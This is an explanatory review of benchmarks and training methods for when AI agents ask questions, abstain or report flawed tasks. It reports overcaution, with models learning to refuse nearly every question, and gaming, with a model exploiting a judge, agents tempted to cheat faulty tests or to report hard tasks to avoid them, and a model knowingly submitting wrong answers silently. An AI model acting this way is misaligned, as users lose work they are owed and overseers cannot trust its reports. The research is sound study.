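*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents a test in which guessing almost never works. HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half on changing code in large software projects and half on writing database queries. People edited each task to contain three to five gaps, 1,131 in total. In 42% of the gaps, a necessary value is missing. For example, one query has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, such as "countries in the Middle East", which different users would list differently. The remaining 22% are contradictions, such as a request for statistics about northern California schools that names southern ones.

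The agent can call a tool named ask_human with a question. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, compares the question with the task's list of gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without the tool and at least one model passed it close to 90% of the time when given all the answers.

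Agents discover most of the gaps only while working, so an agent that can ask questions only at the start would miss them. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in the query tasks when it could explore the database, compared with 11% when it had only the task description and ask_human.

### Scoring the questions

HiL-Bench scores the agent's questions as well as its results. Precision is the share of questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines the two:

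Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 14.5%. An ordinary average would be 44%, which is far too high for an agent that interrupts someone 50 times. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

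The measure treats all questions as equally burdensome and all gaps as equally important. It also matches each question to at most one gap, so an agent gains nothing by combining two questions into one, even though a busy person might prefer that.

### Pass rates with and without the answers

Trinh and colleagues tested four models first with complete task descriptions, then with incomplete descriptions and access to the ask_human tool. The table gives pass@3 and the scores for the questions as percentages.

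| Model | Passed with all information | Passed with ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database queries** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 55.3 | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 22.7 | 54.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 59.2 | 35.6 | 44.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 61.2 | 54.3 | 57.5 |
| **Coding** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3 | 2.0 | 23.5 | 56.5 | 33.2 |
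| GPT-5.4 | 67.3 | 1.3 | 27.0 | 52.3 | 35.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7 | 5.3 | 36.2 | 47.5 | 41.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1 | 9.4 | 34.6 | 26.3 | 29.9 |

The pass rates are much lower than the recall might suggest because an agent must resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four only 13% of the time. GPT-5.3-Codex asked between one and two questions per task on average, although every task had at least three gaps. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per query task, but nearly two thirds of them did not address a gap.

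Newer models have improved, especially at coding. GPT-5.5 passed 32% of the coding tasks and 27% of the query tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 15% and 39%. The published results don't cover later models, which may do better.

Trinh and colleagues also used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failures. The GPT models mostly acted on false beliefs without detecting a gap. In one run, GPT-5.4 based its query on a database column even though its instructions stated that the column did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. It did this in eight of 20 query runs in which it had ask_human but pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In those eight runs, neither a missing channel nor a failure to notice explains why the model didn't raise the problem.

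### Rewarding a model for good questions

Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 120 tasks from one domain and tested it on 30 new tasks from each domain. The model earned 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also earned a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found, but nothing for passing the task. In a task with four gaps, finding each with a single question earned 4 × 0.3 + 1 = 2.2.

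With four gaps, a question that finds a new gap adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 to the reward and a bad question subtracts 0.1, so asking raises the expected reward if the chance of finding a gap is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. That is a low threshold if every question interrupts a person.

After training, precision, recall and the pass rate all rose in both domains. A model trained only on database queries also asked better questions in coding tasks, and vice versa, though these gains were smaller. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve alone, rather than habits specific to one kind of task. The higher pass rate is good evidence that the questions were useful, since training didn't reward passing. But every task in training and testing had several gaps, so the model may also have learned that there is always something to ask. Testing it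 on tasks without gaps would show whether it now asks needlessly. Each domain also had only 30 test tasks, so one task changes the pass rate by more than three percentage points.

### How often agents ask

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* counted questions in 300 sessions of simulated office work, all with some information removed from the task. The prompt warned agents that the task might lack critical information and instructed them to use the ask_user tool for any missing details. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The paper describes GPT-5.2's rate as over-asking, which is debatable because every task had something missing, although agents could complete some of the tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 asked in more sessions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but succeeded in fewer, 3% compared with 11%.

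*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao et al., 2026) tested newer models on 74 web tasks. In 38, the agent looks for information, and in 36 it takes an action such as ordering food or booking a stay. A language model played 44 users, including retired people and students. It rewrote each request in the user's own words, often leaving out requirements, and could answer up to five questions. On information tasks, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, while none of the other seven models did so in more than 5%. Agents asked more often on action tasks, where the rates for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 rose to 53.5% and 49.3%, though Grok 4.6 still asked in only 2.8% of runs.

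Only 24% of the 609 questions concerned a requirement that the user had left out. Another 53% concerned something the user had already stated, and 23% had nothing to do with any requirement. Some of the 53% were probably still useful. For example, a user who wanted to approve an offer would expect the agent to ask "Shall I send this offer now?", even though the question repeats a known requirement. On action tasks, agents asked questions in 78% of the runs where the user wanted to review the work first, mostly to get confirmation, compared with 16% of the runs where the user told them to go ahead.

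### What the answers are worth

Asking can help considerably when an agent has too little information. *AMBIG-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to turn 500 descriptions of software problems into vague summaries. When the prompt required agents to question a simulated user, they fixed up to 74% more of the problems than when they had only the summary. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full description, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54%. Part of the benefit may come from extra help, because the simulated user also knew which files needed changing.

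The agents rarely asked without encouragement. In a separate test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave them either a full description or a summary and let them decide whether to ask questions. With a neutral prompt that permitted questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none for 44% of the summaries. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when told that success depended on having all the details. With a moderately encouraging prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions for 91% of the summaries and 95% of the full descriptions, so its questions did not show that it had noticed missing information. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it could have missed later questions from agents that explored first.

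Waiting too long can make an answer useless. In another experiment, *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* disabled questions and supplied the missing information at fixed points in the run. On short tool-calling tasks with an unclear goal, agents passed 78% of the time if they learned the goal a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths, 39% at seven tenths, and 40% if they never learned it. Information about which data to use lost its value more slowly because agents could find some of it by exploring. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked questions, their first came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, which would be late for a question about the goal.

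According to the paper's abstract, clarification after the midpoint of a task is worse than none, but the detailed results support this only in some cases. On software-repair tasks, learning the goal nine tenths of the way through still raised the pass rate from 46% to 71%. Each figure is imprecise because it comes from only about 20 combinations of task and model.

Many failures have causes that a question wouldn't fix. In PersonaCUABench, average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original instructions to 44.1% with the rewritten ones. Li and colleagues examined the runs that lost points. In 59.9%, the agent worked on what the user asked for but got it wrong. Only 17.1% lost points solely on requirements the user never mentioned. In another 11.2%, the agent stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a review, and the checker counted this as a failure. When the researchers forced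 GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its task completion on rewritten requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Choosing between a question and a refusal

Sometimes an agent should decline instead of asking. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests whether models can choose between answering directly, calling a tool, asking for a missing detail and admitting that they can't answer. Every question needs live data, a database or a specialised tool, so a direct answer is always wrong. The researchers created cases where the model should ask by removing a detail that the tool requires, and cases where it should decline by writing requests related to the tool but beyond its abilities, such as asking for students' grades when the tool holds only their records.

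GPT-4 Turbo did best among three OpenAI models from 2024, choosing the right response to 64% of 300 questions. Open-weight models of the time scored between 43% and 51% on the full set of 3,652. A model that always gave the same kind of response would score about a third. The Llama models tended to call a tool whatever the situation. Qwen 2.5 asked for missing details more than half the time, but when it couldn't answer, it rarely said so and instead replied directly or asked for more information.

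If the refund agent's payment tool is missing, asking for the order number only delays telling the customer that it can't issue the refund. A benchmark that counted every question as good judgement would reward this mistake. Training a model to decline or ask can also make it less accurate at ordinary tool calls. When Ross and colleagues added examples of declining and asking to a small model's fine-tuning data, its accuracy at ordinary tool calls fell from 58% to 52%, although its accuracy on When2Call rose from 48% to 68%.

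### The same models in different software

How often an agent asks also depends on its harness, the program around the model. AM-Bench ran the same five models in each of four harnesses, 20,160 runs in total. On incomplete tasks, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs in the harness NullClaw and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in Codex, NanoBot and OpenClaw. Since the models were the same, the difference comes from the harness. A model's rate of asking, such as 23% of sessions, therefore describes that model in a particular harness. Huang and colleagues conclude that harnesses differ more than models in how often agents ask, but that conclusion depends heavily on NullClaw, since the other three harnesses are within about two percentage points of one another.

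Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate how much answers would have helped, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task. For tasks with no stated goal, the estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6%. For tasks with missing constraints, it rose only from 0% to 3.2%, because agents seldom asked about them. A missing goal gives an agent an obvious reason to ask, but an agent can finish a task without noticing that a constraint is missing. The estimates are optimistic because they assume that one question would recover all the missing information.

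### What simulated users distort

Most of these tests use a language model to answer the agent's questions, which can make asking look more or less useful than it is. HiL-Bench probably makes it look more useful. Its ask_human tool replies immediately and has the exact answer for every gap, whereas a colleague might reply the next day or not know the answer. The tool's reply "irrelevant question" also tells the agent that it has not found a gap. A smaller bias makes asking look less useful, because the model behind the tool can wrongly dismiss valid questions. In a check by Trinh and colleagues, it recognised 91% of them.

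PersonaCUABench probably makes asking look less useful than it is. Li and colleagues found that 78% of the simulated users' answers added details that were not in the task and 9% contradicted it. In one case, an agent asked which year the user meant. All four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026, but the website had data only for 2024, and all four runs failed. With the original request, the agent asked nothing and succeeded. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask on action tasks with complete instructions also lowered its completion rate, from 58.3% to 47.2%, as the simulated user introduced new constraints and the agent followed them. Real users also add conditions when asked, and an agent should respect them, but the checker still tests for the original result.

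Simulated users may also start with better requests than people do. Li and colleagues cite a study that replaced the simulated customers in another benchmark with 451 people. The simulated customers were more polite and verbose than the people, and gave more complete information at the start. If that is typical, agents need to ask real users for clarification more often than they need to in these tests.

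### When an assumption is better

For small gaps, a sensible assumption can be better than interrupting the user, but HiL-Bench mostly leaves out such cases. Trinh and colleagues rejected any gap that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries or port 8080. The benchmark therefore detects agents that guess when they should ask, but it can't show whether they would choose sensible defaults.

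An agent can often find the answer itself. In Ambig-SWE, Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked about what it couldn't find. It obtained almost as much information with an average of 4.0 questions as Qwen 3 Coder did with 6.0. Weaker models more often asked which files to change, which they could have learned from the code. Agents can also make correct assumptions. When a vague summary didn't say how a program should interpret two-digit years, Qwen 3 Coder fixed the problem correctly by relying on its knowledge of published standards. Vijayvargiya and colleagues note that such assumptions may inflate its score on the vague summaries, and that some models may have seen these public problems during training.

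The refund agent can reasonably assume that the money should go back to the card the customer paid with. If the customer placed two orders, it can check whether the shop has already refunded one of them. If neither has been refunded, the agent has no good default and should ask, unless a mistake would be easy to reverse. In that case it could refund the later order and tell the employee what it assumed. HiL-Bench would give no credit for this. In PersonaCUABench, however, Li and colleagues checked the simulated users' ratings with a secondary judge that accepts "a question, a stated assumption, or a flagged risk" as ways of handling an omission. An agent in an action-only format could make the same assumption but couldn't tell the employee.

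## Can training restore abstention and asking without making agents give up too often?

Ordinary training gives "I don't know" no more reward than an error, so the obvious remedy is to reward it more. Several teams have tried this since late 2025, and most of their models made far fewer errors. But the reward is hard to set. If the reward for abstaining is too high, a model stops attempting its tasks. A model trained to ask questions may also keep asking when it doesn't need to.

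### Three-valued rewards

A three-valued reward gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. The refund agent's earlier group had three correct amounts, four wrong ones and one "I don't know". With L = 1, the group's rewards have a mean of −0.125 and a standard deviation of 0.927.

| Answer | Number in the group | Score | Advantage | Advantage when errors score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
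| Correct amount | 3 | 1 | +1.21 | +1.29 |
| Wrong amount | 4 | −1 | −0.94 | −0.77 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | +0.13 | −0.77 |

The abstention now gets a small positive advantage. If the group had five correct amounts and two wrong ones, the abstention's advantage would be −0.44, so the same reward discourages abstaining on tasks the agent can usually do. The agent can also now learn from impossible tasks, from which it learned nothing before. In a group with seven made-up amounts and one abstention, the abstention gets an advantage of +2.65 and each made-up amount gets −0.38.

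### When abstaining pays too well

The right reward for abstaining depends on how good the model already is. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward r for "I don't know". By the formula derived earlier, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above (r + 1)/2.

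| Reward r | Threshold (%) | Granite 2B: abstained (%) | Granite 2B: correct (%) | Qwen3 4B: abstained (%) | Qwen3 4B: correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25 | 0 | 49.1 | 0 | 60.6 |
| −0.25 | 37.5 | 7 | 46.4 | 6.5 | 60.0 |
| 0 | 50 | 78 | 15.0 | 16 | 55.7 |
| 0.3 | 65 | 100 | 0 | 41 | 48.0 |

Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly and Qwen 67.5%. A model that can't tell which questions it will get right should abstain on all of them once the threshold exceeds its average accuracy. Granite roughly followed this pattern, as its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold rose from 37.5% to 50%. Qwen's average accuracy was still above the threshold at r = 0.3. The test had only about 100 questions, so the percentages are rough.

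Granite abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended mathematics problems before training, too rarely for the reward to have any effect, and it never abstained afterwards. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, this version abstained on 39% of the problems, but it solved only 35%, compared with 66% for the version that never abstained. Its error rate was only eight percentage points lower, a poor return for solving 31 percentage points fewer problems. Replacing answers at random teaches a model to abstain but doesn't show it which problems to abstain on.

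### Penalties from 0 to 20

*Reinforced Hesitation*, the method in *Honesty over Accuracy*, varies the penalty L instead. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth, using penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its error rate fell below 2%.

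Higher penalties made training less stable. At L = 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80. By step 300 this had fallen to about 10%, while the model still abstained on more than 95% of the hard ones. At L = 20, it ended up abstaining on everything and scored 0. The model trained at L = 10 scored 0.559 when the researchers graded it with the same penalty of 20, so training can fail to find behaviour that would earn a higher reward.

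The models also gave up on some puzzles they could have solved. When the researchers let the L = 1 model retry puzzles it had abstained on, its accuracy rose from 77.5% to 92.5%.

Stating the penalty in the prompt did not substitute for training. The researchers told eleven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a correct one. On school mathematics, medical questions and graduate-level science, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of the answers wrong.

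### Why a model that gives up keeps giving up

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* why standard training struggles to reverse a collapse into abstention. If a model abstains 99% of the time, all eight attempts are abstentions in 92% of groups, and the model learns nothing from those groups. They also prove more generally that as one outcome comes to dominate, the training signal shrinks in proportion to the probability of the other outcomes.

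In one experiment, agents in a maze could look for the goal or retreat to a safe square that was much easier to reach. Reaching the goal earned 1, retreating earned 0.4, and hitting a wall or running out of time earned 0. Agents trained with GRPO, or with a similar algorithm called RLOO, soon retreated every time. With RLOO, this happened at every tested reward for retreating of 0.3 or more, while at 0.1 the agent stopped retreating altogether.

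Their remedy, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) · log P(success) + c · log(1 − P(error)),

where c, between 0 and 1, sets how much avoiding errors matters. The logarithm of P(success) falls without limit as successes become rare, so the pressure to succeed grows when the agent is about to give up. In practice, the algorithm divides a fixed amount of credit among the successes in a group. At c = 0.5, a lone success gets a share of 0.5, while each of five successes gets 0.1. A group that contains only retreats still teaches the agent nothing, which may be why more attempts per task improved the results.

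Arora and colleagues also trained a language model to play Minesweeper, where each move uncovers a square and uncovering a mine ends the game. Without any reward for surviving, the model won 67.4% of its games and hit a mine in 17.0%. At c = 0.5, it won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. Caution may have kept the model in safer positions that it could still win. With RLOO and the same value of c, it won no games and hit no mines. The experiment is useful evidence about agents because the moves are irreversible. But a model that plays safe until its turns run out has learned to stop silently, since the game gives it no way to explain itself.

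On AIME, a mathematics competition, the method cut a 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%. The model's success rate also fell by 3.1 percentage points, a loss of about a seventh of its correct answers. A single model handled five levels of caution, each described by a sentence in the prompt. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, by contrast, a model trained with the penalty stated in the prompt responded only weakly to it. Arora and colleagues have not tested their method on coding agents or long tasks.

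### Rewards that depend on the question

A fixed reward for refusing is the same whether the model nearly always gets a question right or nearly always gets it wrong. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, found that such a reward works badly for agents that search Wikipedia over several steps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it reached 49.3% accuracy. When they added a reward of 0.05 for refusing, the model refused 99.9% of the questions. In theory, that reward should favor refusing only on questions where the model has less than a 5% chance of success. But refusing is much easier to learn than searching, so the model probably started refusing before it had learned to search.

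A model that had first learned to search from 5,000 examples did not collapse. With a refusal reward of 0.2, it refused 23.9% of the questions, but its accuracy fell from 55.2% to 48.8%.

Adding unanswerable questions to the training data worked well for three of four models in the mathematics experiments described earlier, but gave erratic results here. When these questions made up 30% of the data, the model that started without search examples refused 52.2% of the test questions, while the model that had already learned to search refused 1.8%.

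Zhang and colleagues' own method estimates p, the model's chance of answering each training question correctly, before the main training starts. The basic reward for refusing is

1 − p^γ,

where γ, the "courage" factor, lies between 0 and 1, and p is never set below 0.05. At γ = 0.2, refusing earns 0.45 if the model has a 5% chance and 0.13 if it has a 50% chance. Refusing is the better choice when p is below about 25%. During training, the method also lowers this reward if the model refuses more often than expected and raises it if the model refuses less often.

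With this method, the model that had learned to search refused 19.2% of the questions and got 52.9% right, four points more than with the fixed reward of 0.2. It got about 28% wrong, nearly the same share as with the fixed reward. The method requires an extra pass over the training data, and Zhang and colleagues tested it on only one model. They also warn that a model trained this way may refuse more questions about minority cultures or in languages it knows less well.

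*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids the extra pass by estimating difficulty from the training group. It starts from a three-valued reward with L = 1 and adds 1 − 2p to each abstention's advantage, where p is the share of non-abstaining attempts that were correct. In the refund agent's group, p is 3/7, so the abstention's advantage rises from +0.13 to +0.28. If five amounts were correct and two were wrong, the adjustment would lower the advantage from −0.44 to −0.87.

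Pan and colleagues adjust the advantage because changing the reward itself would shift the group's mean and weaken the credit for correct answers. When they tried changing the reward, accuracy fell by 0.76 points. The final method left accuracy almost unchanged, at 72.6% against 72.7% with the fixed reward. Abstention was more accurate on 17 of the 31 datasets in AbstentionBench, but if the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would still occur more than a third of the time. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the benefit remains unproven.

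### Paying for the reason

An employee who reads "I don't know" still has to find out what went wrong, so *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) rewards a model for naming the missing information. On an unanswerable question, abstaining earns 0.3, and an explanation that a second model judges correct earns another 0.7. On an answerable question, a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1.

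These numbers favour specific objections. Suppose a model thinks a question is unanswerable with probability q, and has a 50% chance of answering it correctly if it is sound. If the model can explain the fault, abstaining pays when

q > 1.5 × (1 − q),

so q must be above 60%. If it can't, abstaining earns only 0.3 when the question is unanswerable, and q must be above 83%. But the model has no reason to admit doubt about a sound question, because even a wrong answer earns more than "I don't know".

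Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct first on written examples and then by reinforcement learning on questions, about 30% of which were unanswerable. The original model refused 9.4% of the unanswerable test questions and almost never gave a correct explanation. The trained model refused 68.1% and correctly explained the fault in 55.1% of all the unanswerable questions. The written examples mainly improved the explanations, since the model trained without them still refused 65.1% of the questions but explained the fault in only 8.5%.

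Without the penalty for needless abstention, the model declined 36.2% of the answerable questions, compared with 20.4% with it. Liang and colleagues conclude that the method preserves performance on answerable questions, because accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. However, the same training without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, so learning to abstain reduced the gain by about ten points.

### The price in correct answers

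The table shows what these methods gave up for each error they avoided. Each row compares a model trained to abstain with a similar one trained without that incentive. The row for *Abstain-R1* covers only answerable questions, so it leaves out the method's main benefit, which is on unanswerable ones.

| Method and test | Wrong (%) | Correct (%) | Correct answers lost per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
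| Reinforced Hesitation, L = 1, mathematics | 11.4 → 6.3 | 88.6 → 87.6 | 0.2 |
| Reinforced Hesitation, L = 10, mathematics | 11.4 → 2.8 | 88.6 → 62.9 | 3.0 |
| Reward based on difficulty, search questions | 43.6 → 27.9 | 55.2 → 52.9 | 0.15 |
| *Abstain-R1*, answerable questions | 32.0 → 22.4 | 67.5 → 57.2 | 1.1 |
| GracefulRL, AIME | 79.1 → 8.9 | about 21 → 18 | 0.04 |

A developer gains from the trade if avoiding one error is worth more than the number of correct answers in the last column. The figures are little evidence of which method is best, since the models and tests differ. A model that is wrong 79% of the time can avoid many errors while losing few correct answers. The two mathematics rows for Reinforced Hesitation are comparable, and they show that extra caution loses more correct answers for each error avoided. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lost about seven correct answers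 for each further error avoided. That is worthwhile if an error does as much harm as ten correct answers do good, but the loss is far too high for homework help.

Nearly all these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar training in an open-weight model with 501 billion. On factual questions, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0.5 and an error 0, which is equivalent to a three-valued reward with L = 1. The developers first taught the model to abstain with examples drawn from an earlier version's answers. For reinforcement learning, they then chose questions on which the model's attempts earned different scores. These questions made up only about 3% of the reinforcement learning tasks.

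Wrong answers became rarer during training, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed about the same. The training also reduced the harm from longer reasoning. Of the test questions on which the model abstained at low reasoning effort, 41% became wrong answers at high effort before training, compared with 12% afterwards. An earlier five-level reward distinguished confident answers from hedged ones, but the model learned to exploit how the judge inferred confidence from the wording of answers.

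### Training agents to ask

Learning to ask good questions is partly separate from learning when to ask. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* describes an experiment on the first skill. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid one to 15 details and rewrote the rest as a short request for an image. Qwen3-8B questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

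With one question per hidden detail, recovery rose from 27.7% to 78.2% after training. When the model could not ask questions, recovery was about 14% both before and after, so the improvement came from the questions. The improvement also carried over to a study with 76 people, who each tried to reproduce a photograph and could stop answering at any time. With the trained model, they answered an average of 2.8 questions instead of 4.9 and took 440 seconds per image instead of 534, and their images were closer to the originals. The trained model's questions were about 21 words longer, so asking fewer of them did not necessarily reduce how much people had to read.

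The model was less good at deciding when to stop asking. When it could choose how many questions to ask in simulations, it asked too few and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than with a fixed number. Its training had always fixed the number, so it had never practised this decision. Every request was missing something, so the experiment can't show whether the model would ask needless questions about a complete one.

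A reward can also account for what the user is likely to know. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask questions before a coding agent starts work. They rewarded questions that a typical user could answer and questions about the kinds of information that most affected success, such as error messages. The agent fixed about as many problems with this model's questions, which averaged 3.0 per task, as with GPT-5's, which averaged 5.1. The simulated user answered from the full problem report, but real users may know more or less than such a report contains.

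Reflection AI trained Beam on some tasks that required it to ask a simulated customer for missing details, and found that the model then also asked unnecessary questions in other conversations. The developers added two graders to the reward for helpfulness. One penalised unnecessary content, such as follow-up questions, and the other penalised withholding an answer, for example by asking for clarification instead. Unnecessary questions became less common, but such penalties could also suppress useful questions if a grader misjudges them.

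### Separate actions for asking and handing over

An agent that works mainly through actions can still have ways to involve the user. The phone agent in vivo AI Lab's *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) has fourteen actions, including two for this purpose. When an instruction has several possible meanings, the agent uses clarify to ask the user a question, with optional answers to choose from, and resumes the task after the reply. It uses call_user for steps it shouldn't take on its own authority, such as a payment or a deletion. This action pauses at the current screen, gives a reason and hands control to the user.

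The refund agent could use `clarify` when a customer has two orders on the same day, and `call_user` when a refund needs a manager's approval. A third action, `terminate`, ends the task and marks it as a success or a failure. The model learned the format of these actions earlier in training. Supervised fine-tuning on checked examples then taught it when to involve the user and when to carry on.

### Paying agents to report flawed training tasks

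All these methods require developers to decide in advance how to score a message. Another proposal is to let an agent report faults in its own training tasks and reward it when a report turns out to be true. The agent might report that an order does not exist, that two instructions conflict or that a test rejects correct work. Developers could then repair the task, and the agent would learn that accurate objections are rewarded.

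Someone has to check the reports, and the checker will make mistakes. Suppose 2% of the tasks are flawed, and the checker confirms 90% of true reports and 5% of false ones. If a confirmed report earns 1 and a rejected one costs nothing, an agent that reports every task without looking at it earns

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.067

per task on average. That is more than the 0.05 that led Zhang and colleagues' model to refuse nearly everything. In 1,000 tasks, the checker would confirm 18 real faults and 49 false ones, so a developer who deleted every task with a confirmed fault would mostly be deleting sound ones.

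A penalty of 0.2 for each rejected report makes blind reporting unprofitable, at about −0.12 per task. If the agent thinks a task is flawed with probability q, a report is then worth

0.88q − 0.14(1 − q).

The agent may still report a task to avoid working on it. Suppose a report ends the task. If the agent has a 90% chance of completing the task when it is sound, reporting has a higher expected reward than attempting it only when q is above 54%. If that chance is 10%, the threshold falls to 21%. The agent would therefore report hard tasks too readily, and these are often the ones it most needs to practise.

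Letting the agent continue after a report and scoring the work separately would remove this bias. The threshold would be about 14%, regardless of the task's difficulty. This would suit simulated tasks, but an agent that learns to object and then carry on might do the same with an irreversible payment. Tasks with irreversible steps should require the agent to wait for a reply.

Agents can also have an incentive to cheat on faulty tests rather than report them. An agent earns 1 for passing a faulty test by cheating, but 0.88 on average for reporting the fault, even if it is certain the test is faulty. To make reporting the better choice, a confirmed report would have to earn at least 1.14, and the agent would have to give up its score for the task.

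No published experiment seems to reward a model for finding real, unplanned flaws in its training tasks. The closest work uses planted flaws. Liang and colleagues reward correct explanations of why a question is unanswerable, and the HiL-Bench training described earlier rewards questions about details that the researchers removed. Planted flaws are easy to check because the developer knows the answer. A developer could mix some into ordinary training to measure how often the checker is wrong, though an agent may learn to recognise how people plant flaws rather than flaws in general.

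For now, developers use other systems to find flawed tasks. Before training, Reflection AI uses a judge model to flag contradictory requests, insufficient tools and unfair scoring rules in its tool-use tasks. At vivo AI Lab, a program checks failed attempts first for a fault in the phone or network, then for one in the task or its scoring, and attributes the failure to the model only if it finds neither.

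In one example from vivo, a user asked the agent to compare prices on two shopping sites and buy from the cheaper one. The agent compared the prices but could not pay because the account had no payment method. The system cut the purchase from the recording and rewrote the request to cover only the comparison, which turned a failure into a correct example. The system could instead have used the recording to teach the agent to tell the user that a payment method was missing.
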